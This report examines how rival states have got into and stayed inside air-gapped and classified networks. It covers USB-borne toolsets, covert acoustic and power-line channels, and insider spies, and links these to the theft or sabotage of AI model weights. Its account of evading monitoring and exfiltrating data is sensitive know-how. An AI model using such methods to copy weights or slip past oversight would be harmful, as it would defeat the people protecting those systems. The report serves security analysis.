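# Gaining and keeping access to isolated high-security networks of rival states

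## What is an isolated network, and why would a rival want to stay inside one?

Military commands, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories run some networks with no outside links, or only a few heavily guarded ones, so that foreign spy services cannot reach them over the internet. Rival states have still got in by carrying malicious software across on memory sticks, recruiting insiders, going through contractors, and altering equipment before it reached the buyer. Some of these operations went unnoticed for years, while other attempts failed.

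That history bears on the newer question of whether a state could get into a rival government's artificial intelligence project and stay there undetected. The answer depends a good deal on what "isolated" means and what the intruder wants to do.

### What isolation amounts to

The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, in which a protected system has no network connection to outside networks. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, adds that data may cross only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. A lot of data can therefore still cross an air gap, but not automatically.

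Officials use the term "air-gapped" more loosely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) also applies it to networks that exchange data with others through a "cross domain solution", a gateway that blocks everything by default and passes only data that meets preset rules. A network that an official calls air-gapped may therefore have no link at all or a filtered one that runs all day, and an intruder's prospects are quite different in the two cases.

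A classified network is a government network for secret information, kept apart from public networks but often spread over many sites. The United States has several, including SIPRNet, which carries information up to the level of secret, and JWICS, which carries top secret material. *Secret IP*, an archived description of the SIPRNet service, lists connections of up to one gigabit per second, dial-up access for remote users and links for units in the field. JWICS began as a core network for military intelligence, but according to the US Defense Department its users now treat it as "the daily system" because switching to and from SIPRNet is a nuisance. These are office networks for very large workforces. Like a lone air-gapped computer in a locked laboratory, they have no open path to the internet, but they have little else in common with one. Someone who gets onto a classified network at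 one site may be able to reach many others through the network itself.

A one-way data link is a middle option between full separation and an ordinary connection. It is usually built around a data diode, which is hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A secret network can use an inward-pointing diode to import files without letting anything flow back out through it, and a power station can use an outward-pointing one to publish its readings without letting anyone send commands in by that route. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, 2026 guidance on industrial control systems from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries, describes the device's limits. A diode controls only the direction of data, so an inward-pointing one carries a malicious file as readily as a harmless one, and the danger then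 lies in the software that opens the file on the trusted side. The NCSC therefore wants hardware to check the structure of untrusted data before any software reads it. It also warns against installing two diodes that point opposite ways and leaving software on the trusted side to manage the traffic, since that amounts to a two-way connection. The Australian guide describes paired diodes as a common arrangement, but with separate filters for each direction.

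An isolated network still has to let some things in, mostly because it would otherwise stop being useful. Analysts need fresh reports and engineers need outside data. Software needs repairs too, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre names routine maintenance and patching among the ways an air-gapped network can become compromised. An owner who refuses updates ends up running old software whose flaws may be public knowledge, which the NCSC calls "self-established obsolescence". Machines also wear out, and their replacements come from factories and warehouses that the owner does not control. Outside firms often design the system, install it and come back to service it.

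A rival state can also reach an isolated network through an insider, a person with legitimate access who uses it for that state, knowingly or not. In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, told a conference that the force's networks are air-gapped and so beyond cyberattack, and that rivals are generating an "insider threat" instead, according to the Free Press Journal's *‘Espionage, Not Honey Trap’*. Dixit is right about insiders but overstates the protection an air gap gives. The Australian guide cites public examples of attackers crossing one on removable media, and an employee who plugs in the wrong memory stick may not know they are helping a foreign service.

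### Getting in is one task of four

Attackers targeting an isolated network must do four things: enter it, reach the system that holds or controls what they are after, communicate with that system to get information out or send instructions in, and stay hidden for as long as the job takes.

Sella Nevo, who directs a research center at the policy institute RAND, divides the work in much the same way in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo lists getting into the network, moving around inside it, overcoming protections on the target itself, such as encryption, and avoiding detection. Each step may require its own undisclosed software flaw. Nevo doesn't list communication, probably because it is easy on most networks. Nevo's main example is the SolarWinds operation, attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which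 used a software company's updates to plant hidden entrances in 18,000 organizations. The attackers installed further malicious software in just over 200 of them. That software contacted servers on the internet for orders, and human operators steered every intrusion by hand, which would be impossible without an internet connection.

Suppose a defense ministry keeps its missile test results on an isolated network of 400 computers. Every three months a technician services the printers and brings a memory stick with updated printer software. A rival's spy service hides an implant (software or hardware secretly placed in a system to give an outsider access) on the stick. In January the technician plugs the stick into the computer that runs the printers, and the implant starts up. The spy service has gained entry, but it has learned nothing and does not know that the implant is running.

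The test results sit on a different machine, which the printing computer has no permission to open. The implant can collect only what people print, which is mostly leave forms. If a test report does pass through the queue, the copy has to wait until the technician returns in April, because no line leads out of the building. It leaves then only if the technician uses the same memory stick again and nobody wipes it at the gate. The spy service reads the report and decides what it wants to see next. Its instructions go in with the July visit and the answer comes out in October, nine months after entry. During those months the ministry might replace its printers or hire another contractor, or a guard might wonder why a memory stick holds more on the way out than it did on the way in.

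If each of the four tasks had an even chance of success, and the chances were independent, one operation in sixteen would succeed at all four. In practice, the chances are not independent. Searching the network for the right machine and sending messages both leave traces, so progress on reaching and communicating tends to make hiding harder. A well-placed insider, however, can solve several tasks together. An employee with the right clearance can enter openly, may already know where the files are, can sometimes carry them out, and does not look out of place. But a spy service cannot place such a person wherever it likes, and people change jobs or lose their nerve.

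An intruder must also stay hidden for as long as the access lasts. Persistence means keeping access over time, through restarts, repairs, staff changes and searches, and dwell time is the period between an intruder's entry and discovery. The NCSC calls monitoring the last line of defense, but notes that operators sometimes switch off alarms during maintenance to avoid false alerts, and an intruder can take advantage of this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says a gateway that handles complex files is unlikely ever to stop all data smuggling, because the ways of hiding one message inside another are effectively unlimited. The gateway can only reduce how much gets through, and how much that helps depends on what the intruder came for.

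### How long the access has to last

Shirey distinguishes passive attacks, which aim to learn something from a system, from active attacks, which aim to alter it or affect how it works. Spy services carry out both kinds quickly or slowly, which gives four purposes that require access for very different lengths of time.

A state that wants to follow a rival's plans needs a steady supply of current documents, since last year's plans lose their value. It therefore needs access for as long as it remains interested, which can easily mean years. A narrow channel is enough because the volume of text is small. A page of 2,000 characters is about 16,000 bits, which would take 16 seconds to send through a hidden channel that carries 1,000 bits a second.

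Stealing files is finished once a complete copy is outside the network, and the owner can't undo the theft by later discovering the intrusion and closing it. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the speed of the channel. A file of one terabyte (a trillion bytes) would take roughly 250 years at 1,000 bits a second and about three months at a million bits a second. Someone with a portable drive might need one afternoon. The limits that a gateway places on hidden traffic can therefore greatly slow bulk theft through the gateway, but they don't affect someone who copies the files to a drive.

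Slow interference means spoiling a process gradually, so that the owner blames bad luck or bad engineering. The access, or at least the implant's effect, has to last until the damage adds up, but each unexplained failure gives the owner a reason to investigate. The attacker must understand the process well enough to make the faults look natural, which usually means studying it first. An implant can carry fixed instructions and work without communication, but then nobody outside can correct it if the owner changes something.

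Disruption on command is over in minutes but may need the longest access of the four. The attacker wants to be able to stop a system on a day of its own choosing, which may be years away or may never come, and the implant has to survive every update, replacement and search until then. The attacker also needs a way to get the command in. A preset trigger removes that need, but then the attacker has to guess the right moment in advance. Without some message coming out, the attacker cannot know whether the implant still works, which is a problem when making a threat that depends on it.

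A security team that finds an implant can seldom be certain which of these purposes it was for, because an implant that copies documents this year may be able to delete them next year.

### Why the question matters for AI

An advanced AI project is a target for all four purposes. The most obvious thing to steal is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo explains that nearly everything expensive about building a model goes into producing its weights. Estimates put the cost of training two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, at $78 million and nearly $200 million respectively, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words). A thief needs only one copy of the weights to run the model outside the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. That copy becomes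 outdated as newer models appear, but Nevo thinks it could still put a state years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

A government that fears another state's AI project would first want to know how far the project has got, which only requires reading information, and might then want to slow or stop it. These aims may matter more to it than theft.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build a theory of deterrence on that possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They describe an escalation that starts with espionage, then moves to stealing model weights and covertly spoiling training runs, then to open cyberattacks on datacenters and power plants, and as a last resort to physical attack and wider hostilities. They argue that this is already the default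 situation between the major powers, partly because of the "relative ease" of espionage and sabotage against a rival's project. To spy on most AI companies, they write, a state needs only an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in the office messaging app Slack. They think even a project with underground datacenters would remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

For covert access to serve that purpose, the threatening state would have to get into the network, keep reading it long enough to see a dangerous advance coming, and then have a way to interfere in time. Other analysts dispute that this would be easy, especially against a government project built to Security Level 5 (SL5), meaning protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable states.

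## How has removable media carried attackers across air gaps?

People who work behind an air gap still need to move files, and many of them use removable media such as memory sticks and portable hard disks. Attackers use the same drives. *USBを悪用したサイバー攻撃を解説* (2026), a guide from the Japanese security company Trend Micro, describes USB drives as almost the only way for an attacker to reach a closed network. That leaves out corrupt employees and tampered equipment, but it is about right for malicious software sent from far away.

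### How a drive links the two sides

Each analyst in a ministry might have two computers, one on the internet and one on an isolated network, and use a memory stick to move files between them. An attacker abroad can place an implant on the internet-connected computer by ordinary means, such as a malicious email. When the analyst plugs in the stick, the implant hides a copy of its code on it, and the analyst then carries the stick to the isolated computer.

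The code now has to start running, which may be the least certain step. *Jumping the air gap*, by Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz of the Slovak security company ESET, describes several ways attackers have done this. Some exploited a flaw or a convenience feature in the operating system so the code ran automatically. Others disguised the code as a document, or added it to a real one, and relied on the user to open it. Some toolsets needed a person to start the code on purpose. Once running, the code copies interesting files to a part of the stick hidden from the analyst. When the stick returns to the internet-connected computer, the implant there sends the files out and loads new instructions for the next crossing.

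As with the printer technician's visits, the attacker gets at most one exchange per round trip, but here the timing is irregular because it depends on when the analyst needs to move a file. The attacker can't tell discovery from an analyst's holiday or a wiped stick, because in each case they hear nothing. The code also has to work on a computer that its developers have probably never seen, and nobody can log in to repair it.

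For text, delay is a bigger problem than capacity. Suppose a 64-gigabyte memory stick leaves the isolated room once a week. Filled each time, it would carry out a terabyte in 16 weeks, but its owner would notice that it was full. An implant that used only 1 percent of the space could still take out about 320,000 pages of plain text a week, though a terabyte would then take 30 years. A shared stick therefore suits a spy service that wants documents. It is poorly suited to stealing very large files, unless someone is knowingly carrying them, or to stopping a system on a chosen day, since the stick carrying the order may sit in a desk drawer until the following week.

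### What 17 known toolsets have in common

The broadest evidence on how states have used this route comes from ESET (2021), which compared all 17 toolsets then publicly known for attacking air-gapped networks. The oldest and newest were about 15 years apart. ESET relied on research published by more than ten organizations and did some further analysis to settle technical details. It had discovered and analyzed three of the 17 toolsets, according to NorthSec's *Jumping the air gap*, a conference summary of the work.

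SecurityWeek notes that the review considered only malicious programs that worked together to create a hidden offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker. A common computer worm that reached an isolated machine by accident would not count.

Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz divide the toolsets into connected and offline ones. A connected toolset, like the one in the imagined ministry, has one part on an internet-linked computer, so the attacker can direct everything from abroad. An offline toolset has no such part, so somebody near the target has to prepare the drive, get it into the isolated computer and collect it afterwards. That person risks arrest, but the toolset leaves nothing on an internet-linked computer for security software to find.

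Attackers sometimes send a person to plug in the drive. In 2023 and 2024, Trend Micro investigated laptops that had become infected while their owners were traveling in China and Southeast Asia. Someone had run malicious files directly from a removable drive, yet none of the owners remembered using one. Trend Micro concluded that an intruder had probably plugged in a drive while the laptop was unattended. These laptops were not isolated systems, but an isolated computer in an unlocked room would be vulnerable to the same method.

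ESET found that all 17 toolsets used USB drives to carry data in and out, and that all performed some form of espionage. SecurityWeek reports that all of them targeted only Windows. ESET also judged that every group behind them was an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled, patient attackers whom a state usually sponsors or employs. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* quotes ESET as saying this "without fear of contradiction". It is often less clear which state was responsible, and Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz separate the strong attributions from the controversial ones.

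These 17 are only the operations that somebody discovered, so they can't show how many others there were, how often attempts succeed or how the most careful attackers work. Such operations are also harder to discover than ordinary malware. ESET explains that researchers may need several components, from both sides of the gap, to see how an attack worked. A security team that finds only the internet-connected half may mistake it for routine spying.

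ESET's choice of cases also makes some findings stronger than others. The USB finding is fairly strong, because a toolset that communicated by radio or sound would have qualified too, and none turned up. The espionage finding is weaker, because the review excludes code that carries fixed orders to damage something and never reports back, since such code has no channel. One of Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz's examples is Stuxnet, the sabotage worm that reached Iran's centrifuges through contractors, so "some form of espionage" evidently covers spying that prepares for damage. Most office computers run Windows, and security companies sell most of their monitoring for it. The large clusters that train AI models mostly run Linux, so for them the Windows finding may reflect where researchers have looked more than what attackers can do.

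Four of the 17 came to light in the first half of 2020. SecurityWeek takes this as proof of growing interest among attackers, but discovery dates depend at least as much on researchers' activity as on attackers' interest.

Researchers have described more such tools since ESET published its list of all the known ones. Two belong to a group called GoldenJackal, and one of these had been in use since at least August 2019, more than two years before the list came out. GetUSB.info's *The Return of the USB Worm* (2026) reports another USB-borne spying campaign, which the research group Unit 42 uncovered at a Southeast Asian government organization. The campaign shows that spies still use infected drives, but not that they used these drives to cross an air gap.

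### Agent.btz: a worm on the Pentagon's classified networks

In 2008 somebody plugged an infected drive into a laptop at a US base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then Deputy Defense Secretary, described the breach two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. According to ITPro's *Infected USB caused biggest US military breach ever*, he wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and that the code copied itself onto a network run by Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East. It then spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. Researchers call the worm Agent.btz, and the Pentagon named its response Operation Buckshot Yankee.

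Ellen Nakashima reported in the *Washington Post* in 2011 that analysts at the National Security Agency noticed the worm in October 2008 through its attempts to send signals out of a classified network. An air gap makes this communication the hardest task for an attacker.

In eWeek's *Defense Department Confirms Critical Cyber-attack*, Lynn calls the episode "the most significant breach of U.S. military computers ever". But he describes the harm only as potential, saying the worm created a foothold from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers and was "poised to deliver" operational plans. His account establishes that malicious code reached classified networks and spread there, but not that any secrets left them. Lynn was also arguing for a new approach to cyber defense at the time, so he had reason to stress the danger.

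The worm was fairly ordinary. iTnews' *US military bans USB thumb drives*, written as the ban took effect, cites a *Wired* report that it was a variant of SillyFDC, a worm already known for spreading on removable drives. The case that a foreign intelligence agency was responsible therefore rests mainly on what US officials knew but did not publish. A worm that copies itself onto every drive it reaches is good at getting into networks, especially classified ones that span many bases, but each new copy makes it more likely to be found.

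### GoldenJackal: two toolsets in five years

GoldenJackal's operations were much narrower. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus and a government organization in a European Union country. The tools used against the embassy were custom-made, and ESET has seen them nowhere else. One of their three main components, GoldenDealer, delivered programs to the isolated computers.

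ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that the company's software detected the group's tools at the embassy in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. It also detected the group's repeated attempts against the European organization from May 2022 until March 2024, which used a second, more modular toolset. ESET considers it unusual for one group to field two separate air-gap toolsets in five years.

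Those dates mark when security software detected something, so they do not establish two continuous stays of 23 and 22 months. At the embassy, GoldenJackal may have kept its access throughout the gap of nearly two years between detections, or lost it and come back. The discovery of tools made to cross an air gap also does not show how many files crossed. The evidence does show that the group kept returning to this kind of target, and that detection in 2019 did not stop it from working at the same embassy in 2021. The group had also built a new toolset by the time it turned to the European organization, so exposing one toolset may give the defender only a limited respite.

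### Did the infected drives in Japan infect the closed network?

The newest case initially resembled Agent.btz. On June 25, 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing internal army documents, reported that Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force had spent nearly a year using memory sticks that carried a China-linked virus. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) summarizes the findings. The army received eight drives in March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake in central Japan, and six of them were infected. More than 50 computers had been connected to the infected drives, and nearly half of those computers handled classified data such as unit movements.

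According to Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*, nobody noticed the infection until February 2025, when staff at the Middle Army headquarters in Itami, near Osaka, saw that a computer was running unusually slowly. The drives were counterfeits and had never passed through normal procurement.

Internal documents recorded the drives as procured from Ishikawa Prefecture, in the earthquake zone, but Financial News (2026) reports that the prefecture denied involvement and found no record of it. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) details the findings the army published on September 15, 2026. A member of the headquarters staff had brought the drives in, and investigators could not establish where they came from. Army rules forbade personal drives, but the headquarters entered these in its equipment register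 during the earthquake response, which made them look like official property. Staff also skipped the virus check that the rules required at every use. 埼玉新聞's *感染ＵＳＢ、陸自隊員が持ち込み* adds that the staff did not know the drives carried malware.

Officials have confirmed that staff used the drives from April 2024, including on systems cut off from the internet. Malicious code therefore physically crossed the air gap. But the Defense Ministry says it found no spread to the systems the drives touched and no leak of information. It describes the software as an old type that only copies itself and has no function for stealing data or contacting the outside.

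Newsweek's opening sentence, that the drives "spread" a virus inside a secure network, goes further than that. The figure of 50 computers counts machines connected to the drives, whether or not they were infected. Newsweek says a scan found an infection on the slow computer in Itami, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement. The ministry has an interest in playing the matter down, and it was looking for traces some ten months after the drives came into use. Even so, the public evidence doesn't show that the closed network as a whole became infected. It also doesn't show that any outsider gained access, since software that can't communicate or steal data doesn't let anyone read anything.

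The link to China is also weaker than the headlines suggested. It rests on Nikkei's report that a Chinese hacker group had used the software before, and 三村 notes that neither the army nor the ministry has confirmed it. Old self-copying worms turn up in many places. After the Nikkei report, the regional government of Mie Prefecture in central Japan checked every memory stick in its offices and found malicious software on 47. All of it was old and inactive and had done no damage (林, 2026, *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査*). Trend Micro says that new USB worms have almost ceased to appear since Microsoft stopped Windows from running programs automatically when a drive is plugged in, and that most detections today come from drives infected years ago.

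A single old computer could have infected six of the eight drives by accident, because a self-copying worm infects every drive that someone plugs into a contaminated machine. The infection rate was still far higher than in Mie, where it was about one in 260. A deliberate operation remains possible, but nobody has found evidence that it achieved much.

The military network in this case had rules against personal drives and rules requiring virus checks, but in an emergency both failed for months. A rival state with better software would have had the same opportunity.

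### Sound, radio and power lines

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that data can also leave an isolated computer without a removable drive. Much of this work comes from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In a 2014 experiment called AirHopper, they used radio signals from a computer's display equipment to send data to a mobile phone up to seven meters away, at 13 to 60 bytes a second. In 2016 they sent up to 900 bits an hour by varying the noise of a computer's cooling fans. In 2018 they sent data along power lines at up to 1,000 bits a second when the listener tapped the line feeding the computer directly, and at 10 bits a second when the listener tapped the building's main electrical panel.

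Sending a single page of text by fan noise would take nearly 18 hours. A password or encryption key is much shorter and could be worth stealing this way.

All these methods only get information out. They assume that malicious code is already running on the isolated computer, so an attacker still needs a drive, an insider or an altered machine to get in. They also need a nearby receiver, and an attacker who can place one within a few meters, or on the building's wiring, often has easier options. An attacker who got in on a memory stick can usually get far more data out the same way.

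That probably explains why none of ESET's 17 field cases relied on such signals. Their absence is only moderate evidence that attackers don't use them, since a signal through the air leaves no drive for investigators to examine. Such signals would be most useful to an attacker at a site where drives go in and never come out. Governments shield some sensitive rooms against stray radio emissions, so they evidently consider the danger real.

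### What it costs to close the route

ESET calls removing or disabling every USB port on the isolated network "the ultimate protection", but concedes that many organizations could not accept it. The US military imposed a broad ban in 2008 that, according to an Army lieutenant quoted by iTnews, covered every USB storage device, "from hard drives to cameras to some printers". Units that moved maps, photographs or software updates by hand had to find another way almost overnight. The Pentagon began to readmit drives under strict conditions in 2010.

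Less drastic measures are meant to make it safer to carry drives across the gap. ESET recommends keeping ports only on the computers that need them, cleaning every drive before inserting it, blocking programs from running directly off a drive, and inspecting the isolated machines regularly. It also recommends keeping email off the internet-connected computers that handle the drives, because attackers often use email to reach the first machine. Trend Micro suggests a separate station where staff check each drive before connecting it to the closed network.

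Scanning works best against code that somebody has already identified. It would have caught the Japanese worm if anyone had done it. It is much less reliable against tools built for one target, like those in the Belarus embassy. Blocking all programs on removable drives protects better against such tools because it doesn't depend on recognizing the code, but an attacker can still hide an attack in a document that staff are meant to open.

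Trend Micro says the most precise control is a list of approved drives, which the computer checks by serial number, but warns that someone has to keep the list up to date indefinitely. An audit by Mie Prefecture, a regional government with no enemy known to be targeting it, shows how much work this can involve. 三村 (2026), in *三重県、USBメモリ1万2,357個の調査を完了 マルウェア 47個を確認、私物USB 3,789個は全廃*, reports that the prefecture found 12,357 memory sticks in its offices, of which 3,789, or nearly a third, were privately owned. It withdrew all the private ones by August 21, 2026 and planned to keep a register of every work drive from October.

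Registers can also fail. The Japanese army discovered that it had registered drives its own rules prohibited, and it now plans to record where each drive came from and enforce a check at every use. Both steps take time, so staff will have the strongest reason to skip them in an emergency.

Owners who get rid of drives altogether usually replace them with a filtered gateway or a one-way link, which is easier to monitor than hundreds of memory sticks. But anyone who finds a flaw in the filter no longer has to wait for a person to carry a drive between networks.

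## What have recruited insiders given rival states?

An analyst who carries an infected memory stick across an air gap usually doesn't know it. An insider who knowingly spies can select the important documents and explain them, and is still there after someone replaces a computer. How an insider came to work for a rival state affects what they can reach and how their spying tends to end.

### Volunteers, recruits, coerced employees and planted applicants

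A volunteer already has access and offers it to a foreign state unasked. By the time Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, became a British citizen in 1942, he had contacted the Soviet Embassy in London and offered to spy, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Britain had already cleared him for atomic research. A spy service doesn't have to find a volunteer or risk approaching one. But it can't choose where the volunteer works, and it has to consider whether a rival sent them with false information.

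When an employee is recruited, the service or someone acting for it makes the approach. David Greenglass was a US Army machinist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him, according to Pruitt's account of the atomic spies. This method lets a service target a particular workplace, and a relative is well placed to judge who might agree. But the employee may report the approach, and even if it succeeds, one more person knows the secret.

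Coercion could in principle work on someone whom neither money nor belief would persuade, for instance through relatives living under the rival state's control. Clear public cases are hard to find. The nearest among the atomic spies is George Koval, an American-born Soviet agent whose wife and parents lived in the Soviet Union while he worked in US atomic plants. According to The Times of Israel's *'He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance'*, his biographer Ann Hagedorn thinks he was motivated by both communist belief and a wish to protect his family. An unwilling spy has good reason to hand over as little as possible, and to confess if the authorities can offer safety. Court cases are a poor guide to how common coercion is, because spies on trial have an incentive to claim they were coerced, while spy services have reason to hide it.

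Koval fits better as a planted agent, whom a service trains first and then sends to find a job. The service can choose someone it already trusts, but it can't make the employer hire them or give them a useful post, and any false history has to survive a background check. Ana Montes, an American who spied for Cuba, falls between the two types, because Cuba recruited her in one government job before she moved to a much more useful one.

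### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project, the American, British and Canadian program that built the first atomic bombs, predates computer networks. Soviet spies got past its guarded sites, staff clearances and compartmentation, the practice of giving each person only the information they need.

Fuchs had fled Nazi Germany for Britain in 1933. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how the physicist Rudolf Peierls brought him into the British bomb project. Britain's security service, MI5, had concerns about him, but Peierls vouched for him and he got his clearance. Because winning the war came first, Britain cleared many scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime. Fuchs moved to the United States in 1943 and worked in New York and then at Los Alamos.

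There he had access to the central problem of the design. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* quotes his list of what he told a Soviet agent at a single meeting near the laboratory, which included the possibility of a plutonium bomb, the high rate at which plutonium atoms split spontaneously, much of what scientists then knew about implosion, and the outer size of the explosive charge. Spontaneous splitting can set off a plutonium bomb too early unless the material comes together extremely fast, which implosion achieves by squeezing it from all sides with explosives. The Soviet Union therefore learned about a serious obstacle and the most promising way around it at the same time. In his confession, which the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* reproduces, Fuchs said the worst thing he had done was to give away the principle of the plutonium bomb's design.

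After the war Fuchs joined Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment. Its security officer raised concerns about him in late 1946, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. According to Kassimeris and Price, MI5 found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped contacting his Soviet handlers. He later resumed contact and last handed over information in February or March 1949.

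Intercepted Soviet intelligence cables gave Fuchs away. The United States had collected them under a program called Venona, and by 1949 it had learned from them that someone in the British team had passed documents in 1944. MI5 tapped the telephones of both Fuchs and Peierls, who was innocent. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years on March 1, according to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2020). He had spied, with interruptions, for about seven years.

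Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, worked at Los Alamos in the same period. He was 18 when he arrived, so a background check could cover very little adult life. Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*, a popular account, describes Hall as the only other spy to provide as much information as Fuchs, but "only to confirm" what Fuchs had delivered. This understates the value of confirmation. The Venona cables exposed Hall too, in 1950, but the United States never prosecuted him.

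Koval was born in Iowa in 1913, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and studied chemistry in Moscow. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, trained him and sent him back in 1940 to collect information on chemical and biological weapons, according to a review of Hagedorn's biography (CIA, 2021). He lived under his real name, but when the US Army drafted him in 1943, he said his parents were dead and invented jobs to cover his eight years in the Soviet Union.

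The army put him through an engineering course in New York and then, in August 1944, posted him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. Hagedorn thinks the posting was far more likely a sensible army personnel decision than a GRU arrangement, which some writers have suspected. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* notes that the army picked about a dozen others from the same course. Nobody did more than a cursory background check. The GRU had sent a trained man to the United States, but chance and the army's shortage of technical staff probably got him into Oak Ridge.

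Koval's job was to protect workers from radiation. Compartmentation limits people to the areas their work requires, but a radiation safety officer has to enter nearly all of them. He had a top-secret clearance and could go anywhere in the Oak Ridge complex. In June 1945 the army moved him to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he had free access while its staff developed the polonium device that started the bomb's chain reaction. He gave Moscow the layouts of both plants and methods for producing plutonium and polonium. According to GRU histories, this spared Soviet scientists slow and costly experiments, though the GRU has an obvious interest in looking good.

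Koval left the army in February 1946. The company that ran the Dayton laboratory offered him a job, but he turned it down because the security check would probably have exposed his lies. He returned to the Soviet Union in 1948. The FBI began looking for him only in 1954, eight years after his 18 months of access had ended, while it was investigating somebody else. The public learned of him in November 2007, when President Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal.

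### Why Moscow needed more than one source

Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, thought the first atomic reports, which arrived in 1941, were probably a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. A single spy can't settle that doubt, because a rival who controls the spy also controls everything the spy reports. It is much harder for a rival to fake reports from two spies who don't know about each other.

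Suppose Soviet officers thought there was a one in five chance that any source was passing on planted information. If the chances were independent, two agreeing sources would both be plants one time in 25, and three would all be plants one time in 125. The real chance would have fallen less with each added source, because a rival who planted one false spy might well plant several. Comparing reports also catches honest mistakes, such as a misremembered measurement.

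The spies also saw different parts of the project. Fuchs understood how the bomb would work, and Koval knew how the plants made its ingredients. Greenglass, who was not a physicist, provided a hand-drawn sketch of the implosion bomb. Compartmentation meant that one spy was not enough, but the Soviet Union managed to find several.

Independence also limited the damage when a spy was exposed. Fuchs's confession led investigators to his courier, Harry Gold. Gold, who was also Greenglass's courier, then named Greenglass. Koval reported through the GRU's own network in New York and was not among those arrested in 1950.

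### Ana Montes: 16 years inside US military intelligence

In 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the US Justice Department with a top-secret clearance. She was also studying at Johns Hopkins University, where she told classmates that US policy in Nicaragua was immoral. One of those classmates was working for Cuban intelligence. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) reports that at a New York dinner in December 1984 she agreed without hesitation to help a Cuban official, that she went secretly to Cuba in March 1985, and that in September she started work as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

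Montes was already a Cuban agent when the DIA hired her. She has always denied that Cuba steered her to the agency, but during plea negotiations her lawyer said that the Cubans had told her to apply there and had helped with the application.

The DIA's security checks gave her little trouble. The agency did not then give applicants lie detector tests or psychological assessments, and because it was short of analysts, it granted her access to highly sensitive material before completing her background investigation. When investigators asked about her loyalty in 1986, she replied that citizens may criticize their government's policies. In 1991 she admitted having misstated parts of her past when she applied. Reviewers worried about her honesty but renewed her access, partly because the deception was six years old. She also passed a lie detector test in the early 1990s. In 1992 she used a privacy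 law to request her own security file, and gave the Cubans photographs of the reports in it.

Montes decided early on never to take a classified document out of the building, where guards searched bags at random. She memorized what she read and passed it on in conversation or in notes she wrote later. From 1986 until late 1998 she met Cuban handlers in the Washington area every two or three weeks, or roughly 220 to 340 times. According to the Center for a Free Cuba, a campaign group, prosecutors said Havana sent her coded messages by shortwave radio.

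One person can memorize only a limited amount, but that suited Cuba, which wanted to know what the United States knew and planned. Montes moved to the DIA's Cuba desk in 1993 and became its leading expert on the country. Prosecutors accused her of giving Cuba the identities of four American spies. An insider at an AI project could not memorize a model's weights, but could easily remember that a training run had succeeded and when the next would begin.

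Her ideological motive helped her keep spying undetected. She said she would have refused payment, and the inspectors found no sign that she had received anything like the $2.5 million that Moscow reportedly paid the CIA officer Aldrich Ames over nine years. She lived modestly, so there was no unexplained wealth for anyone to notice. Spies can also go undetected for years without an ideological motive, as Robert Hanssen of the FBI did, selling secrets to Moscow in three separate periods over more than 20 years.

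Her convictions also limited what Cuba could ask of her. She would report only on countries she cared about, and refused to seek out material beyond her own job. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted in a new government, and her original reason for spying disappeared. She continued because she decided that Cuba itself needed her help against a possible American invasion.

A coworker reported suspicions about her in April 1996, after Cuba shot down two small planes flown by an exile group. A DIA investigator interviewed her that November but could not substantiate the suspicions, and the agency renewed her clearance the following spring. By 1998 US officials knew that Cuba had an agent somewhere in their intelligence services, but they thought the agent most likely worked at the CIA. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that agencies' reluctance to share information had let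 her keep spying for years. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), Hanssen had heard about the case a few months before his own arrest and could have warned Moscow, which could have warned Havana.

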